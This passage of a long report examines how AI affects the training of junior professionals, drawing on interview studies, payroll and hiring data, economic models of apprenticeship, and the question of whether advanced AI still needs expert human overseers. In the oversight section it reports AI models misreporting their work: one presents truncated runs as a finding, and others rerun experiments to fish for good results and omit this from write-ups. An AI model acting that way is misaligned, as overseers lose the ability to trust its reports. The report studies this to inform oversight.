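In the third phase, five other seniors each reviewed two juniors' work. They had 12 minutes per junior to look at the code, a written summary of the problem, and everything the junior had typed to the AI.

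One senior inferred from these records that the codebase had overwhelmed a junior who asked what a particular function did. Another saw a "prompting spiral" in the record of a junior who kept asking for new fixes. A third noticed that a junior who had solved all three faults had also let through unrelated changes, and advised reading the AI's edits more carefully. Feng and colleagues did not check whether the seniors had guessed correctly what the juniors were thinking.

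A record like this might have helped the senior colleague notice the payments engineer's mistaken belief. Feng and colleagues propose routinely collecting such records in "prompt and code reviews". A junior would submit her code with a description of the problem and the result she expected, the two or three most important prompts, and a short explanation in her own words of why she chose the solution.

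They have not tried this in a workplace, where it could run into trouble. One senior in the study warned that AI already produces so much code that tired reviewers may let mistakes through. Reading prompts as well would add to their work. A junior who chooses which prompts to share may also leave out the embarrassing ones, which are probably the most revealing. The explanation in her own words might therefore be more useful than the prompts, provided she doesn't ask AI to write it.

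The seniors disagreed about reviewing juniors' prompt histories. Three thought the histories could show them how a junior thinks when there was no time to work side by side. Two preferred to sit down with the junior and solve the problem together. Another compared examining someone's prompts to questioning what they had looked up on Stack Overflow.

### Which questions still go to a person

Juniors in the study often took basic questions to AI first, partly because their seniors were busy. But they wanted to ask a person when they needed to know why the team had done something. One said that AI can't help when "the reason for a decision is sitting in someone's head". Another preferred to ask whoever had written the code. A third used an AI model trained on the company's sparse documentation, and its answers had sometimes misled them.

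Two juniors said they spent some of the time AI saved them talking with coworkers about design, where there is often no right answer. If that is common, juniors may be replacing poor conversations with better ones. But one senior said juniors routinely messaged him that something was broken, with no theory about the cause. They were still asking him, but they had skipped the thinking that would have helped them learn from his answer.

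*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) found a clearer shift in what interns and junior developers in Brazil asked their senior colleagues. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked seniors how to implement something or which library to use. Instead, they asked whether their solution fitted the company's rules or the system's design. One said his questions were more elaborate than before because he could explain what was causing the problem.

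A senior would probably rather answer these questions, and a junior may learn more from the answers. But Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to look for the gaps in understanding that juniors used to reveal by asking questions.

### Using AI only where they can check it

The Brazilian juniors said they decided when to use AI based more on whether they could check the result than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One engineer used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't tell if the output was wrong. Many juniors gave AI routine work such as page layouts and automated tests, and avoided it for business rules and overall system design. Juniors who follow this rule get regular practice at judging AI output, and they have to learn each new skill some other way before using AI for it.

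The participants probably do not consistently limit their use of AI to work they can check. Most of them also said that AI let them finish tasks in programming languages they had not mastered or use libraries they had never used before. On a financial project, one junior let AI write a business rule that he did not understand. The client found the mistake, and the team had to reverse operations. He was one of three participants whose deadlines already assumed they would use AI.

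Time pressure also mattered in the debugging study, where several juniors said they would not have used AI if they had had much longer. One admitted trusting the agent more than themselves in unfamiliar code, where errors are hardest to spot. So the rule may hold only when juniors have time.

Self-reports are a weak test of such habits. Nearly all the Brazilian participants said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied having become dependent themselves. Researchers could learn more by planting errors in AI output and counting how many of them juniors catch.

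### Are there fewer juniors?

The three studies involved 47 people, many of whom the researchers found through their own contacts. Interviews can show how a junior comes to lose a task or stop asking a question, but not how many juniors this happens to. Researchers can use employment records to count young workers, but can learn almost nothing from them about what those workers learn on the job.

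The most closely watched count comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It compares workers by age, which is only a rough guide to who is a junior, and sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. In June 2026, young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers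 in exposed occupations.

The 11 per cent fall is a better guide to the supply of future seniors than the 19 per cent shortfall, because part of the shortfall comes from growth in other kinds of work. But even the 11 per cent figure covers receptionists and clerks as well as software developers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across all occupations fell by only about 2 per cent.

The fall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, so the Korean founder who let his juniors go is not typical of the American data.

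Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, came closer to linking the fall to AI by comparing companies. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. A data company's algorithm classified each position as junior or senior. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

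Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Six quarters later, it was about 9 per cent lower at the adopters than if it had kept to the other firms' trend, while senior employment showed no such break. The junior gap was again mainly due to slower hiring. Juniors already at the adopters became slightly more likely to be promoted.

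The job advertisements also give some evidence of the change the Korean seniors described. At adopting firms after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in advertisements for junior positions, with no similar change for senior ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable movement of senior tasks into junior jobs, so the advertisements don't show juniors taking on harder work instead. An advertisement only roughly describes what a new employee will do, but these cover far more workplaces than anyone could visit.

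A 9 per cent fall in junior jobs at adopting firms would not by itself mean a large national loss. These firms had about 16 per cent of all positions in the data. If they had the same share of junior positions, the fall would amount to roughly 1.4 per cent of all junior jobs in the data, and some of the people affected may have found work elsewhere. The true effect could be larger, since many firms use AI without advertising for a specialist.

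Junior employment at the firms that adopted AI began falling in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release and before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers held back on hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If employers overestimated what AI could do, the fall could be temporary. But the Korean seniors' accounts from 2026 suggest that AI has since taken over the work at some companies.

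### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

Something besides AI could have reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. American rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing can discourage companies from expanding.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little support for the idea that higher interest rates explain the gap. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work.

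Earlier overhiring explains more of the fall, at least when counting from 2020. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since dropped by about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 came after November 2022, when relative employment in these jobs was already back to about its 2018 and 2019 level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so overhiring at software companies does not explain all of the fall.

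Education is harder to rule out. Jobs exposed to AI tend to employ graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed shrank from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may also be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case this adjustment would remove part of AI's own effect.

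AI may not be the cause of the drop in junior job openings. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that in exposed occupations, junior openings fell much more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had begun to open in 2021 and 2022, with no break when ChatGPT appeared, and the jobs' suitability for remote work accounted for it. Employers may hire fewer beginners when staff work from home because beginners are harder to train at a distance. If so, apprenticeship would still be failing, but because of remote work rather than AI.

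In the payroll data, by contrast, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only slightly, and young people also fell behind in exposed jobs that nobody can do from home. The studies measure different things, since companies can advertise jobs they never fill. Neither result is strong enough to rule out the other.

The best reason to think AI is responsible for part of the gap is that young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with its help. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. Experienced workers' employment also grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, as we'd expect if AI makes such knowledge more valuable, though the correlation across occupations is loose.

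The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the ADP records, young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 13 points behind those in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In a large government survey, the gap was only about 2 points, which could be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs compared with the whole country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the Census Bureau's recent changes to the survey's population weights.

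Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), writing for France's national statistics office, reported that French employment in computer programming had declined over the previous two years even as the industry's output grew. The same had happened in the United States, and in both countries the decline seemed to affect mainly young entrants. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) is more cautious. It concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and adds that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. However, it also reports signs of a slowdown in young people's employment.

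In Canada, total employment grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025 in occupations with both high and low exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for young workers, but also for less educated workers, whose jobs are usually less exposed, so AI is unlikely to be the only thing holding back hiring. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also found little sign of a large effect, though some people seem to be having more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

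A fall in junior hiring leaves fewer developers in training, whether the cause is high interest rates or AI. The cause matters more for whether the fall will last. Firms that stopped hiring because borrowing was expensive will probably start again when it gets cheaper, but senior developers who have learned to do beginners' work with AI have less reason to give it back to juniors.

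## Why might employers train too few experts?

The Korean founder who let his juniors go asked who would become the next senior, but he had little reason to train that person himself, because a junior who learned the trade at his company could leave for a competitor. The economist Gary Becker described this problem in the 1960s. Employers hesitate to pay for general training, which is training in skills that are also useful at other firms, because a rival can offer the worker more money once the training is over.

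Law firms and banks have trained beginners anyway. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that the beginners' work covered the cost of training them. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. That more than covers her salary, and she accepts low pay at first because she is learning. By the time a rival wants to hire her, the firm has recovered what it spent on her training.

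Suppose the payments engineer costs her company $120,000 a year, including the time her senior colleague spends on her, and her bug fixes are worth $120,000. Training her then has no net cost, so the company loses little if she leaves. If an AI tool can make the same fixes for $20,000 a year, employing her costs $100,000 a year more than using the tool. The company recovers that money only if she later works there as a senior for less than other companies would pay her.

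A junior engineer could offer to work for less in return for training, but she has rent to pay. She could also try to borrow the cost of her training, but a lender can't check what she has learned from a senior engineer and can't repossess it if she fails to repay.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. A company that stops hiring beginners keeps all the savings, but every company that later wants to hire an expert will have fewer to choose from. The damage is harder to see than overgrazing, because a profession can look healthy for years while its existing experts still check AI output well. Lovett expects the problem to be worst where AI does the work that beginners used to learn from and the skills are hard to learn outside a job.

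Lovett presents this loss of experts as a prediction that future data could refute, not as an observed fact. The loss also depends on how often people change employers. A company whose senior staff stay for twenty years gets most of the benefit of training them, so it has good reason to keep training people.

### The floor and the ceiling

AI can also make a trained person more valuable, which gives employers a reason to train more people. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models both effects with one senior and one junior. The junior has no money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the senior passes on knowledge gradually and keeps the value of the junior's work in the meantime.

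AI raises the level of knowledge a junior needs before their work is worth anything, because AI can do the work below that level alone. It may also increase what a fully trained person can produce with its help. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo describes the result as a race between this rising floor and rising ceiling.

Garicano and Rayo's model uses the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI. If the trained worker produces $300,000 a year and the novice $100,000, the ratio is 3. Garicano and Rayo prove that when the ratio is above e, a mathematical constant equal to about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

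A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose the junior can leave at any time and earn whatever her current knowledge is worth, and that she and the senior both discount future income by 10 per cent a year. To keep her from leaving, the senior has to teach her fast enough that her output grows by 10 per cent a year. A longer training period gives the senior more years of her work, but she starts from a lower level and so produces less each year. If training lasts T years, the senior's total profit in today's money is T × e^(−0.1T) times a fully trained worker's annual output.

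This is highest when T is 10. Continuous growth of 10 per cent a year for ten years multiplies output by e, so the best plan starts with a junior who produces 1/e of what she will produce at the end. The senior teaches her everything below that level at the start, for no work in return. If AI can do only work below that level, the senior loses nothing, because teaching that knowledge never earned the senior any work. This is the case whenever the ratio is above e.

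When the ratio is below e, AI can do some of the work that the junior would have used to pay for her training. She has to start at a higher level, which leaves the senior less to teach her and fewer years of her work. In the simplified version, the results are:

| Ratio | Length of training | Senior's profit, in years of a fully trained worker's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
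| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 1.5 |

At a ratio of 2, the guarantee no longer applies, but training will not necessarily collapse. The senior's profit is only about 6 per cent lower than at a ratio of 3. If AI has also raised a fully trained worker's output by more than that, the senior earns more than before AI, even though training is three years shorter. The risk of collapse grows as the ratio approaches 1, and it also depends on the cost of taking someone on. If hiring and equipping a junior costs as much as two years of a trained worker's output, training still pays at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns that the risk of collapse below the threshold is greatest when these initial costs are high.

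Employers would find the ratio hard to measure, and its definition has changed. In an earlier version, Garicano and Rayo divided the value of a trained worker using AI by what AI produces alone, and some accounts of the model still use that definition. An employer applying the threshold has to know which definition it is based on.

A bigger problem for human oversight is that the ratio includes only the employer's gains. Suppose a senior engineer notices that an AI-written change would expose customers' card details to thieves. If the customers and their banks would have borne most of the loss, her skill is worth much more to society than to the company, so the company will train too few people like her even when training is profitable.

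### Who learns from the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy over many generations. People work first as novices and then as experts. Experts can give routine work to novices or machines. Novices who do this work acquire the expert's tacit knowledge, which they use and pass on when they become experts.

In Ide's model, as in Garicano and Rayo's, novices have no savings and can't borrow, so the most they can offer an expert in return for training is to work for free. Ide shows that this can lead experts to automate more than is good for society. For example, suppose a novice would earn $200,000 more over her career if she trained with a leading banker instead of the next person willing to take her. But a machine does her work better, and the banker would gain $50,000 by using it instead of training her, even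 if she worked for free. If she could pay the banker $60,000 to train her, both would be better off. Because she can't, the banker uses the machine, and society loses $200,000 in future income to gain $50,000 now.

In a 2025 version of the model, the price of machines helps determine which of three long-run outcomes the economy reaches:

- If machines are expensive, novices do all the entry-level work and knowledge grows fastest.
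- If the price is moderate, machines do some of the work. More novices want to work with experts than there are places, even for no pay, and knowledge grows more slowly.
- If machines are very cheap, too few novices work with experts to keep tacit knowledge alive. It dwindles towards nothing and growth stops.

Even with more expensive machines, the economy can end up in the third outcome, where no expertise is left, if experts start out knowing so little that few novices find it worth learning from them. It avoids that outcome if people can learn enough in other ways. In the first two outcomes, cheaper machines make people better off immediately but worse off in the long run. In the third, they make people better off in the long run too, because there is no expertise to lose.

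### A rough estimate of lost growth

The 2025 version also includes a formula for how many percentage points of annual growth an economy might lose:

Δg = 100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate without the extra automation, a is the share of entry-level work that machines take over, and x is how much the next generation's knowledge depends on working with experts. θ is how strongly knowledge responds to changes in the amount of learning, and T is the length of a generation in years. One of Ide's examples uses g = 0.02, a = 0.30, x = 0.65, θ = 0.5 and T = 20.

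With θ at 0.5, the formula squares x, which gives 0.4225. Multiplying by 0.30 gives 0.127, so the economy loses about 12.7 per cent of its opportunities to learn and keeps 87.3 per cent. The square root of 0.873 is 0.934, so each generation of experts is about 6.6 per cent less productive than it would otherwise be. Spread over 20 years, this lowers annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points, from 2 per cent to 1.65 per cent.

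After 40 years, that loss would leave output almost 13 per cent lower than without the automation, before counting what the machines themselves add. But Ide offers the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the assumed values. If x were 0.30 instead of 0.65, the loss would be only 0.07 points. If automation covered 5 per cent of entry-level work instead of 30, it would be 0.05 points. The value of x matters most here, because nobody has a good measure of how much people's knowledge depends on working near experts.

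### The same number of jobs with worse teachers

In the 2026 version, automation can slow growth even if every novice still has a job. Novices become exactly as skilled as the expert they work with, and the economy grows because the best experts each train several people. When machines take over part of the routine work, each of these experts needs fewer novices. The remaining novices work with less skilled experts, learn less, and become worse teachers themselves.

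In an example with numbers Ide chose for illustration, each expert needs 1.7 novices on average before the new machines arrive and 1.2 afterwards. Output first jumps by 68 per cent, because the machines are more productive than novices and because displacing novices allows more experts to start producing. But each later generation gains less skill than it would have without the machines, and by the third generation output is no longer higher than it would have been without them. Ide finds that the machines reduce total welfare only if society gives enough weight to later generations.

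Some evidence suggests that a person's first workplace matters this much. Ide cites a study in which economists who finished their training when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. In Spain, young people who happened to have better access to large employers for their first job later earned more, apparently partly because they learned more there. The call-centre experiment by Sandvik and colleagues also fits, since weak sellers gained much more from a strong partner than from another weak one.

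Nobody has yet shown that AI is moving juniors to worse teachers. Ide relies on press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. A beginner may also learn more at a small firm than at a famous one if she works beside the owner every day. Payroll records could show whether graduates are moving to different employers, but not how good their new colleagues are at the job.

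### When juniors have less reason to learn

In the cases discussed so far, employers remove the opportunity to learn. Ide's 2025 version also covers AI that advises people instead of replacing them, which is the case closest to a junior asking a chatbot instead of a senior colleague. In that case, the junior may give up the opportunity herself.

In the model, AI advice helps people who never acquired expertise, so an economy that has lost its tacit knowledge still produces more than it would without AI. But because people can manage better without expertise, novices gain less by learning from experts, and some stop trying to learn from them.

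Suppose an engineer will earn $200,000 a year if she becomes an expert and $80,000 if she doesn't, so expertise is worth $120,000 a year to her. If an AI assistant lets her do work worth $140,000 without becoming an expert, expertise is worth only $60,000. Learning from a senior engineer still means accepting the same low pay and asking the same embarrassing questions, so she might reasonably decide that becoming an expert is no longer worth it.

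A junior deciding whether to learn from experts also has little reason to consider the juniors she could teach ten years later. If many juniors choose not to learn from experts, the next generation will have fewer experts to learn from, which makes learning from them even less attractive. In Ide's model, an economy with AI advisers therefore needs more expertise at the start to avoid the third outcome, although the advice also makes that collapse less painful.

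This risk is greatest when expertise is already scarce. In an economy with plenty of expertise, more novices want to work with experts than there are places. If AI makes some of them less keen, others take the places and just as many people learn. A hospital that struggles to recruit residents is therefore more likely to run out of willing trainees than a law firm that turns away 99 of every 100 applicants.

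But the model assumes that juniors who work near an expert learn from that expert. A junior can work beside an excellent senior at a leading firm and still take every question to AI. The employer could then fill all its trainee places while less knowledge passed from seniors to juniors. In that case the model would understate the harm, and subsidising junior jobs would do little to repair it. Conversely, a junior who asks AI routine questions may still learn a great deal from the senior's reviews of her work.

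There is a little evidence of this kind of substitution among students. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a survey of Harvard undergraduates in which some had used AI instead of asking teachers questions during office hours. They may have found AI more convenient or less embarrassing, as many developers do. The survey doesn't show that they chose AI because they valued expertise less.

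AI can also make expertise more attractive. If an AI assistant raises an expert engineer's income from $200,000 to $300,000 and a non-expert engineer's from $80,000 to $140,000, the gain from becoming an expert grows from $120,000 to $160,000. So when experts can do much more with AI than novices can, seniors profit from teaching and juniors profit from learning.

### How much depends on the assumptions

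In the main version of Ide's 2026 model, all routine work teaches novices equally well. That is clearly false of many jobs. The supermarket apprentices who wrapped meat in a separate room learned almost nothing about cutting it, and they might have worked with the butchers if a machine had done the wrapping. Ide shows in an extension of the model that automating work that teaches nothing makes production more efficient without weakening the transfer of knowledge. But employers may not know in advance which tasks teach. For example, attaching buttons looked like a chore, but it showed the tailors' apprentices how a finished garment fits together.

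Experts might also teach more people if AI saves them time. A senior engineer who spends less time checking routine code could run more projects and take on more juniors in total, even if each project needs fewer of them. But she can't take on more if reviewing juniors' work takes up most of her time and AI doesn't reduce that work. She might instead use the time she saves to teach a smaller group better. Ide thinks the hiring data so far fit a loss of junior places better than an increase.

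Both models also depend on expertise being hard to write down. If AI can learn experts' habits from examples, as the assistant at the software company seems to have done, novices could learn from it without working beside a leading expert. Ide allows for this and distinguishes AI that helps people learn from AI that only narrows differences in their output. Explicit knowledge may also be easier to test, and lenders or employers might be more willing to pay for training if they can verify the result.

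Making expertise explicit could help people learn, but it could also make training them less profitable. If AI can both teach and apply an expert's knowledge, it can do more of the work alone, and a junior has to know more before she is worth employing. The ratio in Garicano and Rayo's model then falls unless expert output rises as fast, and a lower ratio gives employers less reason to train juniors.

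Employers may also create new work for beginners. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic from clerks, but junior analysts then had to clean up data and check complicated formulas. Ide cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. In the model, new tasks for novices speed up growth because the best experts hire more novices. Experts keep using the new way of working only if it raises their output by at least the same percentage as it raises the number of novices they need. For example, a bank that needs 30 per cent more juniors to check AI-written reports would have to produce at least 30 per cent more per senior.

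Some large employers are trying to redesign junior jobs in this way. According to McKinsey Quarterly, Bank of America is taking on nearly 4,000 interns and graduates in 2026, the same as the year before, in roles designed around AI. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, almost three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected AI to reduce it. These are intentions, however, and in June young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was still falling behind. A third of the employers surveyed said AI had already reduced the basic tasks juniors learn from, so even companies that keep hiring beginners may be training fewer experts.

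## Does overseeing advanced AI still need human experts?

A shortage of experts weakens human oversight only if overseers need to be experts. The best AI models of late 2026 still make mistakes that take experience to notice. But they also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it isn't obvious how ten years in a trade would help someone check work like that.

### Mistakes that look like good work

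Some of the best evidence that experts still matter comes from the research group Epoch AI, which has been trying to hand its own work to AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks taken from the jobs of Epoch's staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

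In one of the failures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An overseer reading that report would see a clear claim backed by a real number. To reject it, she would have to suspect that the models had hit the output limit, and people tend to learn to check for this by making the same mistake in their own experiments.

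In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training AI. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. One model wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. The other left them out of its write-up. Both also described old ideas as new. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, and concluded that the best method achieved 15 per cent of the gain in a human-written paper that the models had never seen.

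Epoch repeated its workplace test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An overseer who relied on the benchmarks would not have known which model's work needed more correction.

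These tests show that somebody has to check the work, but not necessarily an expert. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, for example. The tests also come from one organisation that does an unusual kind of research, and the models are improving quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because a model could already do it acceptably most of the time. But if the obvious mistakes disappear first, the remaining ones will be harder for a beginner to catch. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder even to describe.

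### Work without an answer key

Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that passes a software test. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently added some of these harder-to-mark tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

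This gap may not last. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", whereas those from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Grading of this kind depends on people whose judgement the organisation already trusts. If METR's staff could not tell a useful test from a useless one, they could not find out whether the models were improving. They cannot yet use another model to do the grading, because in Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

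### Deciding what is acceptable

Oversight also involves value judgements, not just finding errors. Suppose a hospital's AI marks scans that may show bleeding in the brain. If the hospital sets the tool to catch nearly every bleed, many healthy people will also be sent for further tests. Someone has to decide how many needless tests are acceptable to avoid one missed bleed, and the scans alone can't determine that. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, and distinguishes several places where people make them. In the hospital, a radiologist can overrule a single report, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain patients.

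Even with a better AI, people would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but this only partly supports the case for human experts. A radiologist knows what a missed bleed does to a patient, but that gives her no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Patients or legislators may have a better claim to make that decision. They still need someone to explain the options, and if only the AI can do that, they depend on the system they are supposed to control.

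### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight (Article 14), and organisations that use these systems to appoint competent overseers and support them (Article 26). For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

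Neither article specifies how much competence is enough, or requires an exam or a minimum number of years in the profession, so a hospital could in principle appoint a recently qualified doctor who has always worked with AI. A regulator might object, but would need evidence that she couldn't do the job, and her results when using the AI would probably look fine.

The duties are also not in force yet. They start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. They don't cover most of the oversight at issue in concerns about junior developers, because ordinary programming is not a high-risk use. The Act gives some employers a legal reason to keep competent people, but it does little to make employers train them.

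### When the overseer wears out

Experts can't oversee AI well if the job stops them from thinking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. An agent asks its user to approve one step after another, nearly all of them harmless, and the user starts approving without reading. She also loses track of what the agent is doing and gets out of practice at the work itself. This argument extends Bainbridge's old problem and the "paradox of supervision" at Anthropic.

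Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their AI systems. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop would make later versions harder to oversee, even though nobody intended it.

The first part of the argument is well supported, since researchers have long known that people struggle with long spells of passive monitoring. The evidence that skills fade is weaker. The colonoscopy studies disagree with each other. A brain-recording study of essay writers that Mitchell and colleagues cite had 54 participants, and other researchers have criticized its analysis in print. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the study as suggestive at most. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not measure it.

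Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that well-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that some failures are unavoidable because people with conflicting needs will use the same flexible system. The first point is correct. The second is weaker, since a system could occasionally fail some users and still need much less supervision than it gets now.

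If approving an agent's every step causes fatigue, it is a poor use of an expert. That strengthens the case for automating part of the checking.

### What a proof checker can certify

Machines have taken over more of the checking in mathematics than in any other field. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a matrix, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote at the time that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it.

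Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. Suppose the Lean version defined "polynomially many" so narrowly that it covered only computations with fewer steps than the matrix has rows. Lean would accept a correct proof of that much easier theorem. It would not detect the wrong definition, because it checks only what follows from the definitions.

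So the expert still has work to do, but less of it. She reads the definitions and the final statement, which may take up a few pages, and the machine can check the argument. A field that once needed dozens of specialists to referee such a proof might need only a handful. They must still know the subject well, because a subtly wrong definition looks almost exactly like a right one.

A second case suggests that institutions still want people involved. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists affirmed an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles. They affirmed the version written in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written version, which few people could have read closely anyway. OpenAI had also appointed the physicists itself,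 so outsiders had to trust the company's choice of experts as well as the software.

This method doesn't extend easily to most work. Software can sometimes prove that code meets a written definition, such as a payment never going through twice, but a company can't define in Lean what makes a research plan promising or a diagnosis tactful.

### When the AI knows better than the answer key

Experts' own solutions can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers initially counted as mistakes, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

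An overseer who had compared each answer with the official one would have overruled a correct AI. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests this is a general danger. Combining people with AI tended to improve results where the people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied widely.

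*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding things that effective oversight can mean: people can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or rely on it judiciously enough that the pair outperforms either alone. An expert who knows less than the AI may still manage the first two. For example, she can notice that a calculation violates the conservation of energy without being able to do the calculation. The third becomes very hard because she has to know when her disagreement with the AI is a sign that she is wrong.

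### Helping people judge work beyond them

Researchers have long tried to find out how much expertise a judge needs, and whether AI can make up for a lack of it. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice science questions written partly for this purpose. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, even though they had unlimited web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. On these questions, general intelligence and web search were a poor substitute for training in the subject.

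One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's case, so that the judge only has to decide who argued better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. People chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. The accuracy of AI judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

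That is a large improvement, but the judges lacked only the text. Anyone who had read the story could have answered the questions, and a genuine quotation could often settle them. A quotation from a cardiology textbook won't settle a medical question for someone who lacks the skill to tell whether it applies to the patient.

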